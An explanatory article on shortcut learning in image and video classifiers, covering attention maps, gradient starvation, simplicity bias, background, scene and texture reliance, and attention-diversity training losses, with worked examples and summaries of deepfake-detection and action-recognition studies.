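# Shortcut learning in image and video classifiers, and training losses that spread attention over several regions

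## What is a shortcut, and what does it mean to attend to a region?

Shortcut learning occurs when a model learns a decision rule that gives right answers on data like its training examples but wrong ones on other data. In image and video classifiers, the rule often depends on one small part of the picture. To counter this, some researchers add a term to the training loss that pushes the model's attention maps toward different regions. They hope that a model that attends to several regions will also base its decisions on several regions.

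UNITE, a detector that takes the full frames of a video and labels the video real or fake, shows the problem. *Towards a Universal Synthetic Video Detector* (Kundu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports results for a version trained with the standard objective alone on FaceForensics++, a collection of real clips and clips with altered faces. This version scored 0.00% accuracy on sample videos from AVID, a program that repaints part of an existing video, in this case the background. Every test video was fake, so the model labelled all of them real, while coin flips would have scored about half. A rule such as "fake if the face shows traces of editing" would produce this result, because nobody had edited the faces.

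Face-manipulated video is real footage in which software has swapped or re-animated a face. In fully synthetic video, every pixel comes from a generative model or a graphics engine. AVID's output falls between the two.

### Cues and shortcuts

A classifier is a function that scores each possible label for an image or video and predicts the label with the highest score. A cue is any property of the input that the classifier can use to predict the label, whether people would notice it (a face, a stretch of grass) or not (a faint high-frequency pattern).

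*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) classifies decision rules by how widely they generalize. Most conceivable rules do not fit even the training data. Others overfit, meaning that they fit the training data but fail on new samples from the same source. Routine testing on a randomly held-out part of the data exposes this. A shortcut passes that test because it works on new samples from the same distribution. It fails only when conditions change systematically in ways that the intended solution can handle.

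In their toy example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by position. Nothing in the training set showed which rule the experimenters intended. People use shape, but the network used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters broke the link between position and label.

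An out-of-distribution test uses data that differ in a known way from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues want such a test to have a clear shift, to have a well-defined right answer, and to be hard for most current models. White noise would be a shift, but it has no correct label. The AVID videos meet at least the first two conditions, because the edit has moved from the face to the background and the right label is still "fake".

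Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) assigns each task a set of relevant features and calls any correlation between the label and a feature outside that set spurious. A shortcut occurs when a model bases its decision on a spurious correlation. The survey's running example is a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds. Water in the background is a spurious cue if the user wants the bird judged by its body, but it is relevant if the user wants the bird judged by its habitat, in which case the plumage is spurious.

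Deepfake researchers have treated the face both as the region a detector should attend to and as a shortcut. *Automated Deepfake Detection* (2021) targets forgeries on the face, infers that the useful information should be there and not in the background, and adds a training term to keep the network on the manipulated region. *Towards Generalizable Deepfake Detection with Locality-aware AutoEncoder* (2019) had earlier taken the same approach, because the detectors it compared against relied more on unforged parts of the picture. UNITE was a response to the opposite problem, that detectors attend too much to the face. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed how researchers use the word "spurious" and found that few of them appeal to causation. Most judge a correlation by whether it is relevant to the task, generalises to new data,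 resembles what a person would use, or causes harm. The face is a good cue for a deepfake detector if the standard is relevance, but not if it is generalisation, because the cue fails when forgers leave the face unaltered.

The face example also does not quite fit the survey's definition. Traces of editing in a face are evidence of forgery, so they are relevant features. The error is treating a face without such traces as proof that the video is real. Geirhos and colleagues describe the same error with texture, where a network treats one true attribute of an object as if it were the whole definition. Their broader notion of a shortcut, a rule that works on familiar data and fails when conditions change, covers such cases even though the cue itself is valid.

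### Patches, tokens and heads

A neural network attends to a region by giving the features from that region a large weight in a sum. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a design built around this operation, for translation. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer directly to images. Its Vision Transformer cuts an image of H × W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches, each P pixels wide, so a 224-by-224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196 patches. A learned linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, called a token, and the network adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. One extra token, which doesn't correspond to any patch, gathers information for the final decision. UNITE gets its tokens from an image encoder that another team had already trained.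 Each sample has 64 frames, and each frame has 729 tokens in a 27-by-27 grid.

Self-attention then updates every token with a weighted average of information from all the tokens:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The network uses learned linear maps to compute three matrices, Q, K and V, from the tokens. Each matrix has one row per token, and a token's rows in Q, K and V are its query, key and value. The value is the content that other tokens receive from that token. The entry in row i and column j of QKᵀ is the dot product of token i's query with token j's key, and it measures how well token j matches token i.

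Here d is the length of a query or key vector. Dot products grow with d. If the components are independent with variance 1, the dot product has variance d. Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a range where the softmax still responds to small changes. The softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides by the sum of the results, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Multiplying by V then gives each token an average of all the values, weighted by that token's row. Since each row sums to 1, putting more weight on the face leaves less for the background.

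A head is one such computation with its own linear maps for Q, K and V. A transformer layer runs several heads in parallel, joins their outputs and mixes them with another linear map. Vaswani and colleagues used eight, arguing that a single head averages over information that several heads can keep separate. UNITE has twelve in each of its four layers. But nothing in the formula makes the heads differ, and Kundu and colleagues report that under the standard objective their heads often converged on the face.

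Convolutional networks keep their features on a grid rather than in tokens, with C numbers at each of H × W positions, and a small extra module can weight those positions. *CBAM* (Woo, Park and colleagues, 2018) takes the average and the maximum of the C numbers at each position, runs a 7-by-7 convolution over the two resulting grids, and uses a sigmoid to map the output to between 0 and 1. The network multiplies its features by this map. Unlike softmax weights, these weights don't have to sum to 1, so the module could in principle give every position a high weight at once.

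*Multi-attentional Deepfake Detection* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses several attention maps per image to make the network attend to several parts of a cropped face. It produces the maps with a 1-by-1 convolution, a normalisation step and a function that sets negative values to zero. Each map weights the features into its own pooled vector, so it works roughly like an attention head.

### Adding a term to the loss

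Training adjusts a network's parameters so as to reduce a number, the loss. The standard choice for classification is the cross-entropy loss, L_CE: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. Where in the picture the evidence came from does not enter into it, which is part of why one narrow cue can be enough. A regularised objective adds a second term:

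L = L_CE + λR

In an attention-diversity loss, R is large when the attention maps overlap or cover little of the image, and small when they spread out. The factor λ, zero or greater, sets the weight of R relative to the classification loss. At λ = 0, the model is an ordinary classifier. At λ = 1, lowering R by 0.1 reduces the total loss about as much as raising the probability of the correct label from 0.50 to 0.55. If λ is very large, training will produce better-separated maps but a less accurate classifier.

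Kundu et al. and Zhao et al. both put a weight in front of each term, λ₁L_CE + λ₂R, and set the two weights equal, which amounts to λ = 1 apart from the overall scale. The two terms can still affect training unequally, because R is a sum of distances whose size depends on the features and on the margins the designers chose. The same λ can therefore have a much stronger effect in one system than in another.

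The general form does not determine what the extra term encourages. *Automated Deepfake Detection* uses the squared error between a predicted mask and a target mask, which pulls the network towards the forged region. *A Spatial-Frequency Aware Multi-Scale Fusion Network for Real-Time Deepfake Detection* (2025) uses two extra terms. One encourages strong attention responses for one class and weak ones for the other, and the second keeps the responses consistent across scales, but neither encourages the attention maps to differ from each other.

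### Attention maps, attribution maps and reliance

An attention map holds the weights that a head or attention module gives to each position for one input. The term is used loosely, and Kundu and colleagues take their maps from the output of an encoder block. The network uses these weights, so the map is an exact record of one step in the computation, but only one. The smallest model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and every layer mixes the tokens, so a position deep in the network contains information from other patches as well as its own. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured this mixing. They ran a classifier on an image with and without a cue and, one layer at a time, replaced the features at the cue's location with those from the cue-free run. In early layers, this undid most of the cue's effect on the prediction, even after traces of the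 cue had begun to spread to other positions, but in later layers it undid little.

An attribution map, or saliency map, is an after-the-fact estimate of how much each region contributed to a prediction. A standard method is *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), designed for convolutional networks with or without attention modules. It computes the gradient of one class's score with respect to each feature map in the last convolutional layer, then averages each map's gradients over all positions to get a weight for that map. It adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The result is a coarse heatmap, 14 by 14 cells for some common networks. Unlike an attention map, it belongs to a particular class, so a photograph of a cat and a dog yields one heatmap for "cat" and a different one for "dog". The heatmap's accuracy is limited because the weights are a linear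 approximation to everything the network does after that layer.

Reliance is how much the prediction changes when someone alters a cue or region and holds the rest fixed. Wang and Lu write it as Δ = z_c(x) − z_c(x without q), where z_c is the score of the predicted class c, x the image and q the cue. A positive Δ means that the classifier relies on q, even if the label stays the same. For UNITE, one could take a face-swapped clip, restore only the original face and record how far the score for "fake" drops. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, apply the idea to whole datasets by suppressing shape, texture or colour and measuring how much accuracy falls. They also separate reliance from preference. A network may classify a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as "elephant" because the texture is more salient, yet rely mostly on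 shape in ordinary photographs. The weak point of all such tests is how they remove the cue. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) warns that different operations can destroy unequal amounts of the information that distinguishes the classes, so a larger drop for one cue may reflect a more destructive edit as well as stronger reliance.

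## Why does training settle on one narrow cue?

Training can produce a classifier that relies on only one cue even when several cues in a picture predict the label equally well. Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly computes how the loss would change with each parameter (the gradient) and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower it. Under cross-entropy loss, these adjustments shrink as the model becomes confident in the correct labels. An easy cue produces that confidence early, so the weights on other cues then change very little.

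### Two cues, one larger than the other

Take a label y that is +1 for fake and −1 for real, and two cues, z₁ = 3y and z₂ = y. Each cue gives the label without error, and they differ only in size. A logistic model adds them into a single score, the logit f = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂, and turns it into a probability of "fake" with the function σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^−f). The margin m = yf = 3w₁ + w₂ is positive when the model is right, and p = σ(m) is the probability it gives to the correct label. Differentiating the loss, −log p, gives the direction of each step:

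change in w₁ ∝ 3(1 − p)  and  change in w₂ ∝ 1 − p

Both weights start at zero, and w₁ always moves three times as far as w₂, so the weights stay in the ratio 3:1. The model then multiplies each weight by its cue, so the size of z₁ counts a second time. z₁ contributes 3w₁ = 9w₂ to the margin and z₂ contributes w₂, so z₁ supplies 90% of the logit throughout training.

If training stops at m = 5, then w₁ = 1.5 and w₂ = 0.5. By that point, 1 − p has fallen from 0.5 to 0.0067, so the steps are about 75 times smaller than at the start. If z₂ had been the only cue, the same amount of training would have raised w₂ to about 2.6. The first step on w₂ is the same size in both cases, but when z₁ is present, the model soon fits the examples, so the later steps on w₂ are much smaller.

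| Test condition | From z₁ | From z₂ | Margin | Probability of correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.993 |
| z₁ removed (set to 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| z₁ reversed (−3y) | −4.5 | 0.5 | −4.0 | 0.018 |

Without z₁, the model still gets every label right, but with low confidence, so accuracy alone doesn't reveal its reliance on z₁. When z₁ is reversed, the model gets every label wrong with 98% confidence. The 0% score on the AVID videos may come from such a reversal, because unedited faces were labeled "real" in training.

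### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for frequent features that slow the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a formal definition for cross-entropy. They approximate a very wide network by a model that is linear in its parameters, and split its behaviour into features. Each feature has a strength s, set by the data and the network at the start, and a response r, which is how strongly the trained network reacts to it. Feature i starves feature j if

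dr_j / d(s_i²) < 0,

so that making feature i stronger lowers the network's final response to feature j. They prove that this happens for two features of unequal strength that partly share their training examples.

They also show the effect in a small network that separates two crescents of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, which opened a narrow gap for a straight line. After this change, the network used the horizontal coordinate almost alone. The new boundary ran very close to the data, although a curved one would have left more room. Longer training, a different optimizer and several common regularisers did not restore the curved boundary.

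Real training sets usually contain some examples that contradict the shortcut, which should reduce the model's reliance on it. A fake video with a clean face keeps a high loss, so it continues to produce a large gradient after the model has fitted the other examples. In a two-cue model where z₂ is always correct and z₁ is sometimes wrong, enough training would shrink the share of z₁ towards zero.

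Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show why this correction can fail. They gave a linear model one cue that always matched the label, a shortcut ten times as large that matched the label in 90% of examples, and 298 inputs of noise. After 50,000 passes over 1,000 training examples, the model classified all of them correctly. On test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, it scored below 40%. The model had used the shortcut for most training examples and memorised the exceptions from their noise. By the end of training, the loss was about 10⁻⁹, so almost no gradient remained.

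Puli and colleagues trace the reliance on a shortcut to a known property of logistic models trained by gradient descent. If the model can fit all the examples, its weights tend towards the smallest ones that give every example a margin of at least 1. A large shortcut plus some memorised noise can meet that condition with smaller weights than the reliable cue needs. They therefore propose losses that push all margins towards the same value, and prove that in their linear task, a model with exactly equal margins must use only the reliable cue.

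Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that the pursuit of large margins cannot be the only major cause of shortcut learning. They analyse linear networks trained with squared error, where the error along feature i shrinks as e^(−ηλ_i t), with η the learning rate and t the training time. Features shared by most of the training examples have a larger λ_i, so the network learns them first. When the examples vary within each group, these features also keep more influence after training, even under a penalty that controls the margins. Changing the loss function may therefore weaken a shortcut without removing the advantage that widely shared features have.

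### Ease of extraction and predictive power

A cue's simplicity, like its size, affects how easily a classifier learns it. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes as well as the cue allows. A cue that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece. If the classes alternate in five bands along the cue, the boundary needs four.

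Researchers measured how much a network relied on a cue by shuffling only that cue's values among the test examples. In one data set, a single simple cue competed with 249 complex ones, and every cue predicted the label perfectly. Shuffling the simple cue reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 249 complex cues together had no effect. The networks could learn the complex cues, since they reached 100% accuracy once the researchers removed the simple one.

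The result also held for images. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten digit from MNIST above a photograph from CIFAR-10. A zero always came with a car, and a one with a truck. Four standard convolutional networks reached 100% accuracy from the digit and did not respond to changes in the photograph. One of them, trained on the photographs alone, told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy.

In another test, the simple cue was right only 95% of the time, while each complex cue was always right. The networks still used the simple cue and scored about 95% on new data from the same source, so the bias reduced accuracy even without a change in conditions. Combining several independently trained networks did not help, because each relied on the same cue.

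The bias can be overcome. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the stacked images and obtains networks that do use the photograph. Its method treats the top ranks of a spectral decomposition as the most important features.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that the cue a network will favour can be partly predicted before training. They made images in which shape, colour and texture varied, and trained a linear classifier to read each property from the activations of a network with random weights. Colour was the easiest to read, then shape, then texture. When two of these properties both predicted the label perfectly, the trained network favoured the one that had been easier to read. In a separate task with binary inputs, networks relied more on an easy cue that was right 80% of the time than on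 a hard one that was right 90% of the time.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties of a cue that such experiments often mix. Predictivity is the probability that the cue on its own gives the right label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input. They generated data with known values of both and compared how much trained networks and the statistically optimal classifier relied on each cue. When the core cue was right 90% of the time, networks relied too much on a shortcut that was right 85% of the time but 64 times as large. This bias was stronger in deeper networks.

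In an image version, the two cues were the colours of a circle and a square. A standard convolutional network relied too much on the circle when it covered more pixels than the square, even if its colour was the less reliable cue. The same group trained classifiers on birds against natural backgrounds and found that shrinking the visible background made them rely more on the bird.

Their linear models had almost no availability bias, unlike the example with z₁ and z₂, because the cues in their experiments sometimes err. Many combinations of weights fit the data when both cues are perfect, and the size of the cues determines which combination training reaches. When both cues err, one combination is best, and a linear model can compensate for a cue that is three times as large by giving it a third of the weight. Networks with nonlinear units did not make this correction in the experiments.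 Using some approximations, Hermann and colleagues derive that in a wide network with one nonlinear layer, the more available of two equally predictive cues always has more influence.

Easy cues also tend to take up more of a network's internal activity, even when the network has learned the hard ones perfectly. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report an easy property and a hard one through separate outputs. Accuracy was perfect for both, yet the easy property accounted for much more of the variation in the last hidden layer. Teaching the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not close it. In one image task, however, ResNets represented shape most strongly, although they learned colour fastest. The share of internal activity a cue accounts for is therefore not a safe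 measure of how much the network relies on it.

### WCST-ML: a choice between equally good cues

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) introduces WCST-ML, a test in which the training labels give no reason to prefer one cue over another. It is named after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which psychologists watch which rule a person uses to sort cards. In the training images, all the cues change together. For example, every image in class 1 might show a small red square, and every image in class 2 a medium-sized blue ellipse. The test images contain all the other combinations of these cues. If the network puts a small blue ellipse in class 1, it has used size.

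The experimenters trained a plain feedforward network, a convolutional ResNet and a Vision Transformer, each from ten random starting points. For each cue, they scored the networks against labels that followed that cue alone. With three classes, a network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for every other cue.

On DSprites, a set of simple drawn shapes with colour added, all three network types scored near 100% for colour. The feedforward network and the transformer were at chance on scale, shape and orientation, while the ResNet made some use of those cues, in that order. On UTKFace, a set of face photographs, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of these fully accounted for the perfect accuracy on images like the training set, so the networks had probably also found a cue that nobody had labelled. When the experimenters left out the dominant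 cue, another took its place: scale for the drawn shapes and gender for the faces.

Scimeca and colleagues attribute the ranking to how many parameter settings produce each rule. They trained ResNets to follow a chosen cue, using images with all combinations of the cues, labelled according to the chosen cue. They then disturbed the parameters by varying amounts and retrained the networks on the ambiguous images. Networks that followed colour returned to colour even after large disturbances. Networks that followed other cues drifted towards colour, and those that followed orientation did so after the smallest disturbances. Random starting points are therefore more likely to lead to a colour rule.

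The proposed reason is that simple functions occupy more of the parameter space. Earlier theory bounds the probability that random parameters produce a function f by roughly 2^(−aK(f)+b), where K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants. Nobody can compute K exactly, so Scimeca and colleagues estimated it by the size of the smallest ResNet that could fit each cue's labels. That network had about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for scale, 17,600 for shape and more than 273,000 for orientation.

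This matches the order in which the ResNets used the cues. The evidence is weaker than the match suggests, because it covers only four cues, relies on a rough substitute for K, and includes a disturbance test that put shape ahead of scale. The theory also concerns parameters drawn at random, which is not how gradient descent finds them. The theory is compatible with gradient starvation, since a colour rule may be both quick to learn and reachable from most starting points.

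### The data's part and the learner's part

A shortcut needs a cue that predicts the label in the training data, and a learner that finds this cue easier than the intended one. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) puts both conditions into one inequality. In its linear model, a core cue of strength β_c always matches the label, and a spurious cue of strength β_s matches it with probability α. The spurious cue dominates early learning if

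β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

The two sides are proportional to the first gradient steps on the two weights. The factor 2α − 1 depends on the data. It is 0 when the spurious cue predicts the label no better than chance and 1 when it is always right. The ratio β_s/β_c compares how easy the two cues are to learn. If the spurious cue is three times as strong, like z₁ above, it needs to match the label just over two thirds of the time. If the strengths are equal, no value of α is enough.

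Sometimes the training data is a large part of why a classifier settles on one cue. In Colored MNIST, a digit task that Pezeshki and colleagues used, a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape can predict at most 75% of them. Colour matches 80% to 90% of the training labels, so using it lowers the training loss. Trained with plain cross-entropy, their network scored 23.7% on a test set where the link between colour and label was mostly reversed.

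Adding a penalty on large logits, which limits the confidence that any one cue can produce, raised this to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images. The penalised network still learned the colour cue, but it also learned the shapes, so the training set did contain enough information about shape. The experimenters used test data to choose the strength of the penalty, so the result shows what the method can achieve, and a user may not match it.

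At the other extreme, all the cues in WCST-ML match the training labels equally well, so only how easy each cue is to learn can explain which one a network prefers. But that ease may itself come partly from the data. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks change during training, suggests that the real bias may be towards patterns that occur unusually often, and that these are mostly simple because of nature or the way people collect data. WCST-ML does not rule this out, because its colour patterns may still repeat more often than its shape patterns. A colour looks the same wherever the object is, whereas the pixels of a shape change with its position, size and rotation.

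Which cue a network learns also depends on the training procedure and the amount of data. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares standard gradient descent with Muon, an optimizer that learns cues more evenly. When a spurious pixel in the image was faint, standard training did better because it concentrated on the digit. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as compression, where a complex rule is justified only if it shortens the description of the labels by more than the extra length needed to describe the rule. More data can then move a network from a simple shortcut to a complex, reliable cue, but it can also move a network to a complex cue that is unreliable.

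### Timing

If learning the first cue that fits the examples hinders learning the others, it might help to keep the shortcut unreliable early in training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. They assigned a texture to each of the ten classes and laid one of these textures over every photograph. The texture matched the object's class with probability p, which they call cue precision. At p = 0.10 the texture carries no information about the class, and at p = 1 it identifies the class exactly. The test images combined an object from one class with the texture of another.

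They trained two convolutional networks from scratch at different values of p, then continued training them on images where texture was a strong predictor. The figures below are averages over both networks.

| Early cue precision | Stage | Answers matching the object | Answers matching the texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.10 | Before the later phase | 30.5% | 6.8% |
| p = 0.75 | Before the later phase | 8.8% | 74.7% |
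| p = 0.10 | After 1 pass of the later phase | 4.7% | 82.7% |
| p = 0.75 | After 1 pass of the later phase | 0.2% | 99.4% |
| Either | After 48 passes | 0.0% | 100% |

Networks relied less on texture if it was an unreliable cue to the label early in training, but one pass over the new data in the later phase removed most of this benefit. Degrading the images instead did not work. If texture still predicted the label perfectly, the networks followed it in 98.1% of cases even before the later phase.

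The quick reversal fits the shrinking-gradient explanation. At 30.5% accuracy, the networks had not learned the objects well enough to fit the training examples, so a large gradient remained when the texture became useful. In a similar experiment with handwritten digits, whose shapes are easier to learn, a small convolutional network trained at p = 0.25 still classified 63.3% of the conflicting images by digit after one pass of biased training. Park and colleagues conclude that the shortcut must stay unreliable throughout training. However, their textures are artificial, and networks may learn natural shortcuts more slowly.

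### Even attention with uneven cues

An attention-diversity loss changes how much weight a network gives to each region, but it does not make the cues in those regions equally easy to use. To see the effect, put z₁ and z₂ in different regions and multiply them by attention weights a₁ and a₂ that add up to 1:

f = a₁w₁z₁ + a₂w₂z₂

Suppose first that attention is fixed at 0.95 on z₁ and 0.05 on z₂. The model receives cues of size 2.85 and 0.05, and after training z₂ supplies about 0.03% of the logit. If an added term makes the attention even, the sizes become 1.5 and 0.5, restoring their 3:1 ratio, and z₂ supplies 10% of the logit.

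That is a large gain for z₂, and it may be enough to give the right label when z₁ is missing. But z₁ still supplies 90% of the logit when both regions get equal attention, and reversing z₁ still makes every answer wrong. For the two cues to contribute equally, z₂'s region would need three times as much attention as z₁'s. A loss term that only measures how much the attention maps overlap does not indicate which region holds the harder cue.

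## Which parts of the picture do classifiers lean on, and why faces?

The easiest cue for a classifier to learn depends on the task. It may be confined to one region, such as the scenery behind an object or the face of a speaker, or it may be a texture, which can appear anywhere in the picture. An attention-diversity loss acts on positions, so it can shift weight from a face to the wall behind it, but it can't separate an animal's outline from its fur because the same patches contain both.

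### Backgrounds in object recognition

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and fish, then separated the objects from their backgrounds. Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified 40% to 50% of the test images correctly, against 11% for guessing. Some of that accuracy may come from the editing, because covering an object leaves a patch whose size is a clue to the class. A network trained only on objects against black scored about 23% on the background images, even though it had never seen a background.

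A background that predicts the label does no harm if the network ignores it when the object is in view. To test whether networks do ignore it, Xiao and colleagues pasted each object onto a background from another photograph, either of the same class or of a random class. Both sets have the same cut-and-paste flaws, so the difference in accuracy comes from what the background indicates about the label. A ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, trained on only the nine classes scored 89.9% with same-class backgrounds and 75.6% with random ones. One trained on all of ImageNet fell only from 82.3% to 76.3%. In their tests, neither finer classes nor more data explained much of this smaller drop.

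Some cases were worse than these averages. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class. The network also needed the background to classify about 35% of the images, which it got right as full photographs but wrong when the same object appeared against a random background. Training on random backgrounds raised accuracy on such composites by 17.3 points but lowered it on ordinary photographs. So the background is useful evidence as long as the test photographs resemble the training ones. More accurate ImageNet models were better at classifying backgrounds alone, but misleading backgrounds reduced their accuracy less.

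### Scenes in action recognition

In video, the background is a whole scene, and people tend to do particular things in particular places. Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, measure how far the scene gives away the action in a dataset:

B = log(accuracy from scene features / accuracy of guessing)

A linear classifier fitted to features from a network trained to recognise places named the right action 59.7% of the time on UCF-101, a collection of clips showing 101 actions. Guessing would be right 1.0% of the time, so B, the natural log of the ratio between the two accuracies, is 4.09. In Diving48, all 48 classes are dives in similar surroundings, and B is only 1.26.

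B describes the data. To test whether a trained network uses the scene, an experimenter can remove the person. He, Shirakabe and colleagues (2016) tried an early version of this on UCF-101 in *Human Action Recognition without Human*. Their network scored 84.30% on full frames, 47.42% with the middle of the frame blacked out and 56.91% with only the middle visible. The last two figures add up to more than 100%, so the network must get some clips right from either part alone. The accuracy without the person therefore doesn't measure how much the scene contributed to the original decision. The black box can also leave an arm or a leg in view.

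*Enabling Detailed Action Recognition Evaluation Through Video Dataset Augmentation* (Chung, Wu and Russakovsky, 2022) tested 74 models trained on Kinetics-400, a dataset of 400 actions. The researchers cut the person out of each video along their outline and filled the hole with plausible scenery. The models they tabulate kept about 70% of their accuracy, and one of the better ones fell from 78.10% to 56.14%. Whatever the person was holding stayed in the picture, so a mug could still help a model recognize "drinking coffee". A second test gives stronger evidence that the models rely on the scene. The researchers pasted the person from one clip into the scene of a clip showing a different, randomly chosen action. On average, the models named the person's action in 16.8% of clips and the scene's in 29.5%.

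Choi and colleagues added one loss term that penalises features that reveal the scene, and another that penalises confident predictions on clips with the people masked. After further training on each target dataset, the network scored 20.5% on Diving48, compared with 18.0% without the added losses, and 84.5% on UCF-101, compared with 83.5%. Across the splits of three datasets, the relative gain shrank as B grew, with a correlation of −0.90. This pattern would be expected if the ordinary network had been using scenes, since scenes help on UCF-101 and are nearly useless for telling dives apart.

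Newer models have the same bias. Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025), in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, ran the pasted-person test on CLIP and SigLIP2, two models that learn by matching images with text. CLIP predicted the person's action in 4.32% of clips and the action associated with the scene in 15.07%. For SigLIP2, the figures were 4.06% and 20.01%. Both models received a single frame, so neither could use motion. InternVL3, a language model that accepts video, received several frames and chose from only five answers. Its 78-billion-parameter version still predicted the scene's action slightly more often than the person's, 48.39% of the time compared with 45.73%. The 8-billion-parameter version made almost the same number of scene errors, so increasing the model's size did little to reduce them, but adding frames did reduce them.

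The background mattered most when it was distinctive. CLIP predicted "presenting weather forecast" 89.09% of the time when the background came from a weather forecast, but never predicted "dancing ballet" when it came from a ballet clip.

Rendered video allows tighter control because the same movement can be shown in any setting. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) places each action in three outdoor scenes and finds that models tended to predict a few labels, such as golf, in an autumn park, whatever the person was doing. In first-person video, *Human-AI Divergence in Ego-centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations* (2026) finds that the model erred mainly when surrounding objects were lost, while people erred when the actor and the main action were lost.

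*Disentangling Where and When* (2026) gives weaker evidence from five clips labelled "wash". The classifier was about 90% confident, although the explanation method kept fewer than one of the eight frames as evidence of motion. A sink or running water may have been enough for the classifier to choose the label. The paper cautions that this does not establish a shortcut and proposes testing for one directly by freezing the clip on one frame and checking whether the confidence stays high.

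### Texture and shape

The best-known claim about a cue with no fixed location in the image is that classifiers rely on texture, which Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They created 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, across 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, a ResNet-50's matched the texture 77.9% of the time, while people's matched the shape 95.9% of the time.

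Classifiers rely on texture partly because of ImageNet itself. Geirhos and colleagues tested a version of ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The right label was among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, so a network can learn much of the task without learning outlines. They then repainted every training photograph in the style of a random painting, which made texture useless as a cue. The small-patch network's top-five accuracy on these images was only 10.0%. A full ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose the shape's class for 81% of the images in which shape and texture conflicted.

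Burgert and colleagues object to the way the conflict was set up. The borrowed texture covered the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up local evidence received more texture than shape. People answered by pressing buttons that showed silhouettes of the objects, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead ran suppression tests, which avoid such conflicts. They cut each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the squares to disturb the overall shape, used a 6-by-6 grid to disturb local shape, and smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that remained after each change.

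| Observer | Overall shape disturbed | Local shape disturbed | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 |
| CLIP, transformer version | 96 | 76 | 95 |

The basic ResNet-50 depended far more on local shape than on texture, and better training removed much of that dependence without changing the architecture. Networks for medical images relied more on colour, and networks for aerial and satellite images relied more on texture.

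However, the 6-by-6 shuffle was a more severe edit than the smoothing, which may explain some of the gap between 28% and 80%. Burgert and colleagues found that the shuffle left less than a fifth of an image's shape, while a smoothing filter of this kind left about half of its texture.

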